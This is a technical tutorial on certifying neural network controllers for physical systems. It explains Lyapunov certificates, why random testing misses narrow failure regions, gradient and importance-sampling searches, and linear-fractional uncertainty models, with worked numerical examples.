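# Certifying neural network controllers against rare failures

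## What it means to certify a neural controller

A neural controller is a neural network that takes measurements of a physical system and computes the commands that control it. Researchers have proposed such networks for aircraft collision avoidance, self-driving cars, robot arms and power grids, largely because a trained network can represent control policies that would be hard to write by hand. Developers mostly evaluate these networks in simulation. To certify a controller is to prove mathematically that the controlled system meets a requirement, such as returning to its set point or keeping clear of an obstacle, in every case in a stated set. A proof is most valuable when failures are rare, because thousands of simulations may miss the small set of cases in which the controller fails.

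Control engineers call the physical system under control, or its mathematical model, the plant. The closed loop is the system formed by connecting the plant and controller so that each acts on the other. A certificate is a mathematical object, often a single function or matrix, that proves that every member of a stated set meets a requirement.

### A loop with one state

A simple example is a plant whose single state x obeys x' = x + u, where x' is the rate of change of x and u is the controller's command. With u = 0, the state grows exponentially, and a deviation of 0.01 passes 1 in under five units of time. With the controller u = -2x, the closed loop becomes x' = -x, and every deviation decays as e^(-t).

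An equilibrium is a state where x' = 0, so a loop that starts there stays there. This loop has only one, at x = 0. An equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Asymptotic stability is the sense that matters below. The region of attraction is the set of initial states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium, which for this loop is the whole real line.

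Real actuators have limits, which shrink the region of attraction. Suppose the command cannot exceed 1 in magnitude, so the controller outputs -2x only while |x| is at most 1/2, and -1 or +1 beyond that. For x above 1/2, the loop obeys x' = x - 1, so a state that starts at 0.9 returns to zero, while one that starts at 1.1 grows without bound. The region of attraction is now the interval from -1 to 1. No other controller with the same limit could extend it, because for x above 1 even the strongest command leaves x' positive. Most robots are similarly limited, and Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, considers global stability too much to ask of them. He recommends certifying good behaviour over a sufficiently large region instead.

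### Putting a network in the loop

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function to every entry of the result, though the last layer usually omits the activation. Two activation functions are common in control work. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is max(0, z), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a smooth S-shaped curve between -1 and 1.

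The limited controller above is already a small network, with two ReLU units:

u = 1 - 2·ReLU(x + 1/2) + 2·ReLU(x - 1/2)

A single tanh unit gives a similar but smooth controller, u = -tanh(2x), with the same slope at the origin and the same limits. Its region of attraction is slightly smaller, ending near |x| = 0.957, where tanh(2x) equals x and the system has another equilibrium. Practical networks have many more units and get their weights from training rather than hand calculation, but they use the same operations.

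A controller has to be certified together with its plant. Connecting the controller u = -2x to the plant x' = 3x + u gives the loop x' = x, which diverges from every start except zero, although no weight has changed. Similarly, a proof that the two-unit network's output never exceeds 1 in magnitude holds for every input, but it doesn't prevent the loop from diverging when it starts at 1.1. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, object that much earlier verification work proves input-output properties that a human designer picked, without considering the closed loop. They use a model of the plant to work out which properties the network needs. The loop also makes the mathematics harder. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, points out that a network's output affects its own next input, so any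 looseness in a bound on the output compounds over time.

### Lyapunov functions

A control loop containing a trained network usually has no formula for its trajectories, so a proof of stability has to work without one. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, which generalises the idea of energy. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory.

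For the scalar loop, V = x² works. By the chain rule, V' = 2x·x' = 2x·(-x) = -2x², which is negative except at zero. The state therefore never moves farther from zero than it started, and it converges to zero.

For the plant x' = x + u with any controller, V' = 2x(x + u). This is negative exactly when u lies below -x for positive x and above -x for negative x. We can therefore check an inequality on the network's graph instead of following infinitely many trajectories. The two-unit ReLU network satisfies the inequality for 0 < |x| < 1, and the tanh controller satisfies it for nonzero |x| up to about 0.957. In both cases, this recovers the true region of attraction. The inequality depends on the plant. For x' = 3x + u, the output would have to lie below -3x for positive x and above -3x for negative x.

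When a system has more than one state variable, a trajectory can move from a state where V falls to one where V rises. So engineers work with sublevel sets, the sets of states where V is below some constant. If V decreases everywhere in a bounded sublevel set, no trajectory can leave the set, because leaving would require V to rise. The whole set then lies inside the region of attraction. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the version for loops that move in discrete steps from x to g(x). Every x in a box of states must either have V(x) at or above a threshold, or have a successor that stays in the box and satisfies V(g(x)) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) for some fixed positive κ. They warn against requiring the decrease over the entire box, because that condition is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

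The equilibrium is also difficult to handle by computer, because V' shrinks to zero there and leaves no margin. For continuous-time loops, Li and colleagues exclude a small inner set around the equilibrium and prove that every trajectory enters it in finite time. This is slightly weaker than convergence but usually enough.

Besides Lyapunov functions, the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) lists barrier functions and contraction metrics among the common certificates in control. A barrier function proves that the state never enters a forbidden region, and a contraction metric proves that trajectories move closer together.

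### Three claims about failure

So far the plant has been known exactly. Now suppose its growth rate is an unknown constant a, so that x' = ax + u. With u = -2x, the closed loop is x' = (a - 2)x, which is stable exactly when a < 2. The failure region is the set of states, parameters or disturbances for which the closed loop violates its requirement, which here means the values a ≥ 2. The uncertainty set contains the parameter values, and where necessary the unmodelled dynamics, for which someone claims a guarantee.

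If the engineer trusts that a lies between 0.5 and 1.5, then V = x² gives V' = 2(a - 2)x² ≤ -x², which proves stability for every plant in that range. Tedrake treats a nonlinear case the same way. For the system x' = -x + x³, V = x²/2 proves that the region of attraction is |x| < 1. When the coefficient of x³ can lie anywhere between 3/4 and 3/2, the same V certifies only |x| < √(2/3), about 0.82.

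Widening the uncertainty set slightly too far, to 0.5 ≤ a ≤ 2.0001, brings in a failure region at the upper end. This region makes up about one part in 15,000 of the set. People make three kinds of claim about a loop like this and often confuse them.

- **A clean test record:** N tests found no failure. With a thousand values of a drawn uniformly from the set, all thousand tests pass about 94 times in 100.
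- **A probability bound:** failure has probability below p under a stated distribution. With a uniform distribution and p of one in 10,000, this is true.
- **A worst-case guarantee:** no failure exists in the stated set. This is false.

More sophisticated testing does not guarantee that a controller will never fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification, which searches for a disturbance that makes the system fail, from estimating the probability of failure. A falsification search can find no failure even when one exists. Similarly, checking a Lyapunov function at many sample points does not guarantee that its conditions hold between them, unless a further assumption about smoothness rules out violations there.

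A probability bound is only as reliable as the distribution it assumes. In the example, a is fixed for a given machine and doesn't change between runs. If that machine has a = 2.00005, it fails every time. The small failure probability describes either the engineer's uncertainty about a or the share of machines in a fleet that would fail.

A worst-case guarantee is not always the right requirement. If gusts of wind have no upper limit, no aircraft controller can have such a guarantee. Katz and colleagues instead put an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, because an analysis that only checks whether such a state is reachable rejects the whole system even when that probability is extremely low. They prove this bound rather than estimating it from samples. They divide the state space into cells, use a verification tool to find every action the network could choose somewhere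 in each cell, and assume the worst of those actions and the worst next cell for each random outcome. The bound holds given their model of the randomness. They computed it for collision-avoidance networks loosely inspired by the ACAS X family of aircraft systems.

### Sound, complete, conservative

A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, within its model. Soundness is what separates a certificate from an encouraging calculation, and it is easier to lose than one might think. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) contains a cautionary example, the system in which x doubles at every step. Nothing could be more plainly unstable, yet an optimisation problem set up for local stability verification on |x| ≤ 1/2 has solutions for it. Finding a solution to that problem is therefore no proof of stability by itself. (The direct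 check with V = x² catches the error at once, since V quadruples at each step.)

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call a method complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property really is violated. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead makes genuine counterexamples a requirement for soundness. A tool that raises a false alarm is therefore unsound under the 2024 definition but only incomplete under the 2019 one.

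The field treats a false assurance as far worse than no answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring of the annual competition for verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, gains none for "unknown" and loses 150 for a wrong answer. A tool that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample if other tools disagree.

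A bound is conservative if it rejects some safe systems. The usual cause is over-approximation, in which the method replaces a set that is hard to compute with a larger one that is easy to compute. The scalar loop shows how quickly the resulting error can grow. Advance it in steps of 0.1, so that the next state is 1.1x + 0.1u. With u = -2x this equals 0.9x, and after ten steps any start in |x| ≤ 1 ends within 0.35 of zero. Suppose an analyst uses only the fact that |x| ≤ 1 implies |u| ≤ 2, and ignores that u always opposes x. The bound on |x| is then 1.3 after one step and nearly 14 after ten. These bounds are true, but an analyst who relied on them would refuse to certify a loop that converges from every starting state. Everett notes that some published reachability methods have this problem because they let the controller output its extreme values at every state.

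A poor choice of Lyapunov function has the same effect. Consider a loop with two states, x₁' = -x₁ + 4x₂ and x₂' = -x₂. It is stable because x₂ decays by itself and x₁ then follows it to zero. The natural candidate V = x₁² + x₂² fails, because V' equals +4 at the point (1, 1). With x₁² + 5x₂² instead, V' becomes -2(x₁ - 2x₂)² - 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The first attempt showed only that x₁² + x₂² does not prove stability. Even an exhaustive search over quadratic functions can fail, since, as Tedrake notes, a set of uncertain linear systems may be robustly stable although no single quadratic Lyapunov function works for all of them.

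A concrete counterexample, meaning a state or parameter value for which anyone can simulate the controller and see it fail, is evidence of danger. A method's failure to certify the controller is not evidence by itself. Modern tools report these cases separately. For example, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Liu and colleagues caution that some methods report a violation merely because an over-approximated output set extends beyond the permitted set, in which case the property may still hold.

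Conservatism can also shrink the certified region without changing the verdict. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a network holds an iron ball at a chosen height, and the Lyapunov function V decreases on a larger set than any sublevel set the proof can use. The paper takes this as a sign that the true region of attraction is larger than the guaranteed one. That is plausible but unproved, since a trajectory can leave the set where V decreases before it reaches the equilibrium.

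The examples here were easy because there was one uncertain number and V could be found by inspection. A trained network may have thousands of units, and a real plant has several uncertain parameters that can combine to cause a failure. The structured singular value, a measure of how much combined uncertainty a loop tolerates, is designed for such combinations. Any proof also depends on assumptions about how well the model matches the machine. The question is for which networks, plants and uncertainty sets the worst-case guarantee can be proved in practice.

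## Why random sampling misses narrow failures

Random testing is the usual way to look for failures in a controller. A tester draws parameter values or starting states from some distribution, simulates the closed loop for each draw, and checks the requirement. If each draw lands in the failure region with probability p, then N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 - p)^N, which is close to e^(-pN) for small p. A tester who makes 1/p draws has about a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

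### What a clean record implies

Testers normally don't know p and have only the test results. If all N tests pass, large values of p become implausible, because they would probably have produced a failure. Setting (1 - p)^N equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of 1 - 0.05^(1/N), which is close to (ln 20)/N, or about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand tests without a failure give a bound of about 0.3%, and ten thousand give about 0.03%.

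The 95% refers to the reliability of the procedure. If a controller's failure probability p is above 3/N, fewer than 5% of campaigns of N random tests would find no failures, so a tester who follows the rule rarely states a false bound. To say that a particular controller has a 95% chance of having p below 3/N, the tester would also have to assume something about how common bad controllers are. The bound allows any p from 0 to 3/N, so it can't establish that no failure exists.

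The same reasoning works when the tester wants to know how bad the results can get. *Worst-case search in constrained uncertainty space for robust H∞ synthesis* (Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues, 2025) uses the condition N ≥ ln γ / ln(1 - q), where N is the number of draws. The tester then has confidence 1 - γ that at most a fraction q of further draws would be worse than the worst one so far. Setting both γ and q to 0.01 takes about 460 draws, and setting both to 0.001 takes about 6,900. The formula doesn't depend on the number of uncertain parameters, so a plant with 43 needs no more draws than a plant with one. This is a large part of the appeal of random sampling.

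### A controller with one narrow flaw

Take the plant x' = x + u again, with a controller that adjusts its gain to a measured parameter δ, such as airspeed rescaled to lie between -1 and 1. The designer wanted u = -2x for every δ. The trained network instead produces the gain 2 - s(δ), so the closed loop is

x' = (-1 + s(δ))x

where s is a triangular bump of height h and half-width ε, centred at 0.3. Three ReLU units are enough to build it:

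s(δ) = (h/ε)·[ReLU(δ - 0.3 + ε) - 2·ReLU(δ - 0.3) + ReLU(δ - 0.3 - ε)]

The first unit makes s start rising at 0.3 - ε, the second makes it start falling at 0.3, and the third levels it off at 0.3 + ε. Outside this interval, s is zero and the loop behaves as intended.

The loop is unstable where s exceeds 1. For h = 2, this is the upper half of the triangle, which covers δ between 0.29995 and 0.30005 when ε = 0.0001. In the middle of this band, x' = x, and the state grows as if there were no controller.

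If δ is uniform on [-1, 1], the band has probability 0.00005. Ten thousand draws miss it about 61% of the time, and hitting it with 95% probability takes about 60,000 draws. A tester who saw no failures in 10,000 draws would correctly state that p is below 0.0003, but the flaw would still be there.

Training can miss the bump for the same reason. The triangle is 0.0002 wide, so about 37% of training sets with 10,000 values of δ drawn uniformly contain no value inside it, and their training error is the same with or without the bump. Someone reading this small network's weights would notice a slope of 20,000, but a deeper network can produce a similar slope from ordinary weights, since four layers that each multiply by 12 give 20,736.

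The number of draws needed also depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose each simulation starts at x = 0.01, runs for 10 time units and counts as a failure only if x exceeds 1. The state then has to grow a hundredfold, which requires s above about 1.46. Only 54% of the unstable band meets that condition, so the tester needs about 111,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding a failure. Counting any growth in x as a failure would catch the whole band.

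All these numbers depend on the uniform distribution. Suppose that in service δ follows a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.01, because the machine spends most of its time near one operating point. The probability of the unstable band is then about 0.4%, which is about 13 times the bound the tester stated after 10,000 uniform draws without a failure. If the machine operates only at negative δ, the probability is zero.

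In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) address both the severity of failures and the change of distribution. They simulate many trajectories, record how close each one comes to violating the requirement, and bound a chosen percentile of that closeness with a stated confidence. If every real trajectory stays within a distance Δ of its simulated counterpart, the bound worsens by at most Δ. The method gives more information than a count of failures, but its resolution is coarser. By their formula, 10,000 trajectories are enough to bound percentiles only up to about the 96.6th at 95% confidence, which is far too low to capture a flaw that affects one run in 20,000.

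### When several parameters must align

The number of parameters doesn't enter the rule of three, but it can change p drastically. Suppose a loop fails only when each of several independent parameters lies in a particular twentieth of its range. No single parameter has to take an unusual value, but p is the product of the individual probabilities, so it shrinks with each parameter involved.

| Parameters that must align | Probability of failure | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit |
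|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 59 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | about 1,200 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | about 24,000 |
| 4 | 0.00000625 | about 480,000 |
| 6 | 0.000000016 | about 190 million |

A failure region can also sit in a corner of the uncertainty set, where every parameter is near its limit. An example is the loop x' = (-1 + 1.1m)x, where m is the average of six independent parameters, each uniform on [-1, 1]. The loop is unstable when m exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.909. If each parameter is rescaled to measure its distance from the upper limit, this means that six uniform numbers between 0 and 1 sum to less than 0.273. The probability of that is 0.273^6/720, or about 0.00000057, so random sampling needs over five million draws for a 95% chance of finding a failure. The failure is this rare even though the loop's growth rate is a linear function of the parameters, and an engineer who set all six to their upper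 limits would find the instability in one test.

A regular grid does not solve this problem either. Even ten values for each of 43 parameters would make 10^43 combinations, and Kassarian and colleagues note that a grid can still miss critical combinations between its points.

### When the flaw depends on the state

The size of a region in state space is a poor guide to how often tests hit it, because the control loop moves the state. If the same bump depends on the state instead of the parameter, the system becomes x' = (-1 + s(x))x, and the unstable band is still only 0.0001 wide. But a trajectory that starts at x = 0.8 would have to cross the band to reach zero, and it can't. Since x falls just above the band and rises inside it, the state settles at the band's upper edge, 0.30005. Every trajectory that starts inside the band or above it ends there. With starting states uniform on [-1,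 1], about 35% of tests fail, and ten tests all miss the flaw only about 1.3% of the time.

A simulation with a coarse time step can also hide this failure. If the simulator advances time in steps of 0.01, the state moves by about 0.003 per step near x = 0.3, thirty times the width of the band. The state usually jumps over the band, and the simulated loop converges to zero. This result is wrong if the real controller acts continuously, but if the controller also updates only once every 0.01 time units, the simulation is right and the flaw is mostly harmless.

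Random sampling can also miss a large failure region. For the controller with limited commands in the previous section, every state beyond 1 in magnitude leads to divergence, so the failure region is infinitely large. Tests that start within 0.9 of zero and contain no disturbance never enter it. A disturbance could push the state there, but random disturbances tend to cancel. In the loop x⁺ = 0.9x + w, for example, x⁺ is the next state and the disturbance w can't exceed 0.1 in magnitude. A constant disturbance of 0.1 drives x towards 1. Independent uniform disturbances with the same limit leave x with a standard deviation of only 0.13, so a value near 1 is more than seven standard deviations from the mean.

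Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) gave an early demonstration of this effect with a neural controller in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*. They trained a small ReLU network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then added a bounded error to its measurement of the pole's angle. They measured both the error and the resulting deviation in units of 0.014 degrees. With random errors of up to 5 units, the largest deviation in a simulation of a million time steps was 5.2 units, and the standard deviation was 1.1. A designed sequence of 2,500 errors within the same limit produced a deviation of 31.4 units.

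Wang and colleagues designed the error sequence with a formula, without a long search. They approximated the closed loop with a linear model and calculated how an error at each moment would affect the angle at the end of the sequence. They then set every error to its maximum size, with whichever sign pushed the final angle in the chosen direction. The resulting sequence excites a resonance of the closed loop, which random errors rarely do.

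They conclude that exhaustive Monte Carlo simulation can't certify the safety of such a system. The experiment supports this conclusion when an adversary chooses the measurement errors. If the errors are independent noise, the deviation of 31.4 is so improbable that it may not matter. But engineers often have no good reason to assume independence, and a vibration near the resonant frequency could produce a similar pattern without an adversary. Consecutive steps of one simulation aren't independent, so the rule of three can't be applied to a million steps as if they were a million tests.

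### Searching instead of sampling

The designed attack used knowledge of the loop to choose its next test. Projected gradient descent does this for a much wider class of systems. The tester defines a margin M(δ) that is positive when the loop is safe, starts from a random δ in the uncertainty set, and repeats the update

δ ← P(δ - η∇M(δ))

Here ∇M is the gradient of M, η is a step size, and P moves any parameter that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. Researchers also use the method to find adversarial examples for training networks.

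For the loop with six parameters, we can use the decay rate, 1 - 1.1m, as the margin. With η = 1, each step raises every parameter by about 0.18. The search reaches an unstable loop in five steps from the centre of the set, and it reaches the corner within eleven steps from any starting point. Random sampling needed over five million draws for a good chance of finding an unstable loop.

On the bump example, the method barely helps. The decay rate, 1 - s(δ), is flat over 99.99% of the range, so almost every search stays where it starts. A search can make progress only if it starts on the triangle, which is twice as wide as the unstable band. With carefully chosen steps, about 30,000 starts give a 95% chance of finding the failure, compared with 60,000 plain draws. A fixed step of ordinary size would overshoot the triangle, because the slope there is 20,000.

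Importance sampling still samples at random, but more often from regions where the tester expects failures. To estimate p under the original density f, the tester draws from another density g and weights each failure by f(δ)/g(δ). The sum of these weights divided by the total number of draws is an unbiased estimate of p, provided g is positive wherever a failure can occur under f.

Suppose an engineer suspects instability near δ = 0.3 and takes half the draws from [0.29, 0.31] and half from the whole range. The chance of a hit rises to 0.25% per draw, and about 1,200 draws give a 95% chance of finding the unstable band. Estimating p to within 10%, as measured by the standard error, takes about 40,000 draws instead of two million. If the engineer had suspected -0.3 instead, half the draws would be wasted, and a hit would take twice as many draws as with plain sampling. If all the draws came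 from around -0.3, the estimate would be zero no matter how many were taken.

Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, in *Figures of Merit for Control Verification*, reduce the number of simulations in a different way. They use optimisation to find the failing parameter values nearest to the nominal ones, which gives the largest failure-free set of a chosen shape around the nominal values. They then draw random samples but simulate only those outside this set. If the set has probability 99%, only about one sample in a hundred needs to be simulated.

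The saving depends on the optimiser finding the nearest failure. Crespo and colleagues warn that it can stop at a local optimum. If it does, the supposedly safe set contains failures. They write that "absolute guarantees are not possible". In the bump example, an optimiser that starts at δ = 0 has no slope to follow. If it returned no failure, the tester would treat the whole range as safe and never simulate the failing values.

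### A search on a satellite model

Kassarian and colleagues combine random exploration with a local search and test the combination on a realistic model of a satellite with two large flexible solar panels and 43 uncertain mechanical parameters. The controller is linear, so the results don't apply directly to neural networks, but searching so many parameters is equally difficult for both. Only about 22% of the parameter box corresponds to satellites that could physically exist, and the search has to stay within that part. In the rest, the model has an impossible distribution of mass.

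They maximise the spectral abscissa, the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the closed-loop matrix. A linear loop is stable when this number is negative, and a larger value means slower decay or faster growth. They search locally with sequential quadratic programming (SQP), which repeatedly replaces the objective with a quadratic approximation and the constraints with linear ones, solves this easier problem and moves towards its solution.

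The method normally requires a smooth objective, and the spectral abscissa has kinks wherever two unrelated eigenvalues tie for the largest real part. Kassarian and colleagues show that these kinks aren't a problem when searching for the worst case. Raising either of two tied values raises their maximum, so the gradient of either gives a usable direction. Lowering the maximum, as a designer would want to do, is harder because both values have to be lowered. They assume that the tied eigenvalues aren't repeated roots, and they guarantee convergence only to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum, which may be local optima.

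SQP runs from 100 random starting points ended at different values, which showed that the problem has local optima. A run took 4.7 seconds on average and 51 seconds at most. Another 100 searches each started from the worst sample in a batch of 460 random samples. The worst of all 46,000 samples was less severe than the worst case these searches consistently found. Each batch took about 0.57 seconds with parallel computation, and each search took between 3 and 9 seconds. One batch and its search therefore took less time than drawing all 46,000 samples, and usually found a worse satellite.

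The sampling result is correct. By the rule of three, 46,000 draws show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.007% of satellites drawn the same way are worse than the worst sample. The search found some of those few directly because the mechanical parameters change the eigenvalues gradually, which means that even a mediocre sample gives a useful search direction. A neural controller with a bump in an otherwise flat region gives no such direction, so the satellite results are weak evidence that the same search would find its flaw.

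Kassarian and colleagues also use the search to design controllers. They tune a controller, search for its worst case, add that case to the list it must handle, and tune again. They ran this procedure ten times, and each run took 6 to 12 rounds and 22 to 66 minutes. Every run ended with a controller that passed a final check, a search starting from the worst of 6,910 new samples. They call these controllers robust, which here means that the search found no case outside their tolerances.

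### What a found failure proves

A single failing case disproves a worst-case guarantee, however it was found. The tester only has to confirm that the case belongs to the set the guarantee covers and that the failure isn't a numerical artefact. Checking membership matters for the satellite because a search that ignored the mass constraint could return an unstable satellite that nobody could build.

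Each case found also sets a lower limit on how bad the worst case is, and a certificate can add an upper limit. In the cart-pole experiment, the two limits were nearly equal for measurement errors below 1 unit, so the worst case was known almost exactly. For larger errors, the limits were further apart, and the true worst case could lie anywhere between them.

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. Any N values of δ in [-1, 1] leave a gap at least 2/(N + 1) wide, and a bump of half-width 1/(N + 1) fits inside it. The three-unit network with that bump and the network without it give identical results at all N test values. Only one of them has an unstable band, but no analysis of those results alone can show which. Using gradients to choose the test values doesn't help, because the two networks' gradients are identical there too.

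A limit on the slope of s would rule out the bump. If a proof shows that the slope never exceeds 20,000, and s is zero at evenly spaced tests less than 0.0001 apart, then s can't reach 1 between them. Slightly more than 20,000 tests then prove that the loop is stable for every δ. A grid with the same spacing in six parameters would need about 6 × 10^25 tests, so a practical proof has to use the structure of the loop and not just its behaviour at individual points.

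## Separating uncertainty from known dynamics: linear-fractional models

Most of the equations in a control loop are linear with known coefficients. Uncertain parameters and activation functions usually enter at only a few places. A linear-fractional model therefore splits the loop into a known linear system M and a block Δ that holds everything uncertain or nonlinear. M produces a vector of signals v, and Δ turns v into a vector w that feeds back into M.

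### Closing the loop

Suppose M also has an outside input r and an output y, and Δ is an unknown matrix. The model then consists of three equations:

v = M₁₁w + M₁₂r

y = M₂₁w + M₂₂r

w = Δv

Substituting the third equation into the first gives (I - M₁₁Δ)v = M₁₂r, where I is the identity matrix. If I - M₁₁Δ has an inverse, we can solve for v and get

y = [M₂₂ + M₂₁Δ(I - M₁₁Δ)⁻¹M₁₂]r

M₂₂ is the nominal behaviour, meaning the behaviour when Δ = 0, and the rest is the effect of the uncertainty. When every quantity is a single number, the bracket is a ratio of two linear functions of Δ, which is why the model is called linear-fractional.

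The model is well posed if I - M₁₁Δ is invertible for every Δ in the uncertainty set. For example, a force r acting on a mass of 1 + 0.2δ, with δ between -1 and 1, produces an acceleration y = r/(1 + 0.2δ). In feedback form, this is y = r - 0.2w with w = δy. Here I - M₁₁Δ is 1 + 0.2δ, which is zero only at δ = -5, where the mass would be zero. Since that value is outside the range of δ, the model is well posed.

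Well-posedness is weaker than stability. It guarantees that the signals have unique values at each instant, but those values may still grow without bound.

### Kinds of block

Δ is usually block-diagonal, with a separate block for each source of uncertainty and zeros everywhere else. Engineers rescale each block so that its largest permitted size is 1 and put the actual ranges into M, as with the 0.2 in the mass example. *Input-Output-Data-Enhanced Robust Analysis via Lifting* (2022) describes this convention for single scalars, repeated scalars and full matrices.

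| Block | What it represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real number δ | A fixed but unknown parameter | A mass or a stiffness |
| Repeated real number δI | One parameter that acts at several places | Airspeed, which affects several aerodynamic forces |
| Complex number δ | An unknown gain and phase shift at each frequency | An actuator whose response is only roughly known |
| Full matrix that varies with frequency | Dynamics that the model leaves out | Vibrations of a flexible structure |

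For neglected dynamics, M also contains a filter that sets the maximum model error at each frequency. An engineer might allow 5% error at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and more than 100% near the frequency of a vibration that the model omits.

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, use a complex-valued block to test how much error a loop tolerates at the plant's input. In the symmetric version, they multiply the controller's command by (1 + δ/2)/(1 - δ/2), for any complex number δ with magnitude less than α. With α = 2/3, the factor covers gains from 1/2 to 2, phase shifts up to about 37 degrees, and many combinations of the two. They point out that the combinations matter because a loop may tolerate large changes in gain or phase separately and still fail under a tiny change in both at once.

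### A plant with two uncertain parameters

Roos, Biannic and Evain (2022), in *A new step towards the integration of probabilistic µ in the aerospace V&V process*, test their software on a small plant that also makes a good worked example:

x'' + (0.8 + δ₂)x' + (1 + 2δ₁)x = u

This is a mass on a spring with uncertain damping and stiffness, and δ₁ and δ₂ both lie between -1 and 1. To build the model, write x₁ for the position and x₂ for the velocity, and collect the uncertain terms at the end:

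x₂' = -x₁ - 0.8x₂ + u - δ₁(2x₁) - δ₂x₂

The uncertain numbers δ₁ and δ₂ multiply the signals v₁ = 2x₁ and v₂ = x₂, giving the products w₁ = δ₁v₁ and w₂ = δ₂v₂. Everything else is linear with known coefficients. Each row of the table gives one quantity as a weighted sum of the quantities in the column headings. The measured output y is the position.

| | x₁ | x₂ | w₁ | w₂ | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
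| x₁' | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂' | -1 | -0.8 | -1 | -1 | 1 |
| v₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table is M, and Δ is the diagonal matrix with entries δ₁ and δ₂. Since neither v₁ nor v₂ depends directly on w₁ or w₂, the model is well posed for all parameter values.

Engineers often eliminate the state as well. For signals proportional to e^(st), differentiation is multiplication by s. With u = 0, the equations give x₁ = -(w₁ + w₂)/(s² + 0.8s + 1), so the map from w to v is

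M(s) = -1/(s² + 0.8s + 1) × [2, 2; s, s]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A short calculation gives

det(I - M(s)Δ) = [s² + (0.8 + δ₂)s + 1 + 2δ₁] / (s² + 0.8s + 1)

The numerator is the characteristic polynomial of the uncertain plant, and the plant is stable when both roots have negative real parts. If the parameters move gradually away from zero, the plant can lose stability only when a root reaches the imaginary axis, at s = jω for some frequency ω, where j is the square root of -1. The matrix I - M(jω)Δ is then singular, so we can study stability by finding how large Δ must be to make this matrix singular. In this example we can find the answer directly, because the plant without a controller is stable exactly when δ₁ > -1/2 and δ₂ > -0.8.

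The zeros in Δ are also information, because they rule out couplings that the plant doesn't have. Suppose an analyst ignored them and allowed any 2 × 2 matrix up to a given size, where size is the largest factor by which the matrix can amplify a vector. A matrix with -1/4 in both entries of its first column and zeros in the second has size 0.354 and cancels the spring completely, whereas a diagonal Δ has to reach size 0.5 to do the same. The unstructured analysis would be sound but conservative, because it would include the missing couplings.

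### Powers, fractions and repeated parameters

Parameters can enter the model nonlinearly. Multiplying x by δ² requires passing it through δ twice. If v₁ = x, w₁ = δv₁, v₂ = w₁ and w₂ = δv₂, then w₂ = δ²x, and Δ contains two copies of δ. A cubic needs three copies, because c₀ + c₁δ + c₂δ² + c₃δ³ equals c₀ + δ(c₁ + δ(c₂ + c₃δ)), which has three multiplications by δ. Division needs a feedback loop, as in the mass example.

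Every rational dependence on the parameters fits the model, as Shah and Cortés (2025) state in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, because a rational function consists of additions, multiplications and divisions. The only condition is that no denominator is zero at the nominal values. Conversely, the model produces only rational functions of the parameters, because the closing formula contains only matrix products and an inverse.

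The number of copies of each uncertain parameter depends on how the engineer writes the equations. The expression δ₁δ₂ + δ₁δ₃ uses δ₁ twice, while the equivalent δ₁(δ₂ + δ₃) uses it once. A spring between two masses affects four coefficients in the equations of motion, but its uncertain stiffness multiplies only one signal, the spring's extension, so one copy is enough.

Realistic models often still have some uncertain parameters that appear more than once in Δ. A re-entry vehicle in the benchmarks of Roos and colleagues has five uncertain parameters, but its Δ has 13 diagonal entries because one parameter appears four times and another six. A hard-disk drive has 23 parameters and 27 entries. Larger blocks take longer to analyse, and Lescher and Roos (2011), in *Robust stability of time-delay systems with structured uncertainties*, warn that many repetitions of a real parameter can leave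 an unacceptable gap between computed bounds.

An analyst can't avoid this difficulty by treating the copies of δ as independent. The loop x' = -(0.5 + δ²)x is stable for every δ because δ² is never negative. But if the two copies in δ² could take different values, such as 1 and -1, the loop would become x' = 0.5x, which is unstable.

### Time delays

Every digital controller needs time to compute its command, so its loop contains a delay. At frequency ω, a delay of τ leaves the amplitude of a signal unchanged and shifts its phase by -ωτ. The delay's transfer function, e^(-τs), is not a rational function of s or τ, so an unknown delay must be replaced before it can go into a linear-fractional model.

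The usual replacement is a Padé approximation, a ratio of two polynomials that matches the exponential closely at low frequencies. The simplest is (1 - τs/2)/(1 + τs/2). It has the right amplitude at every frequency but too little phase lag, which makes a feedback loop look safer than it is.

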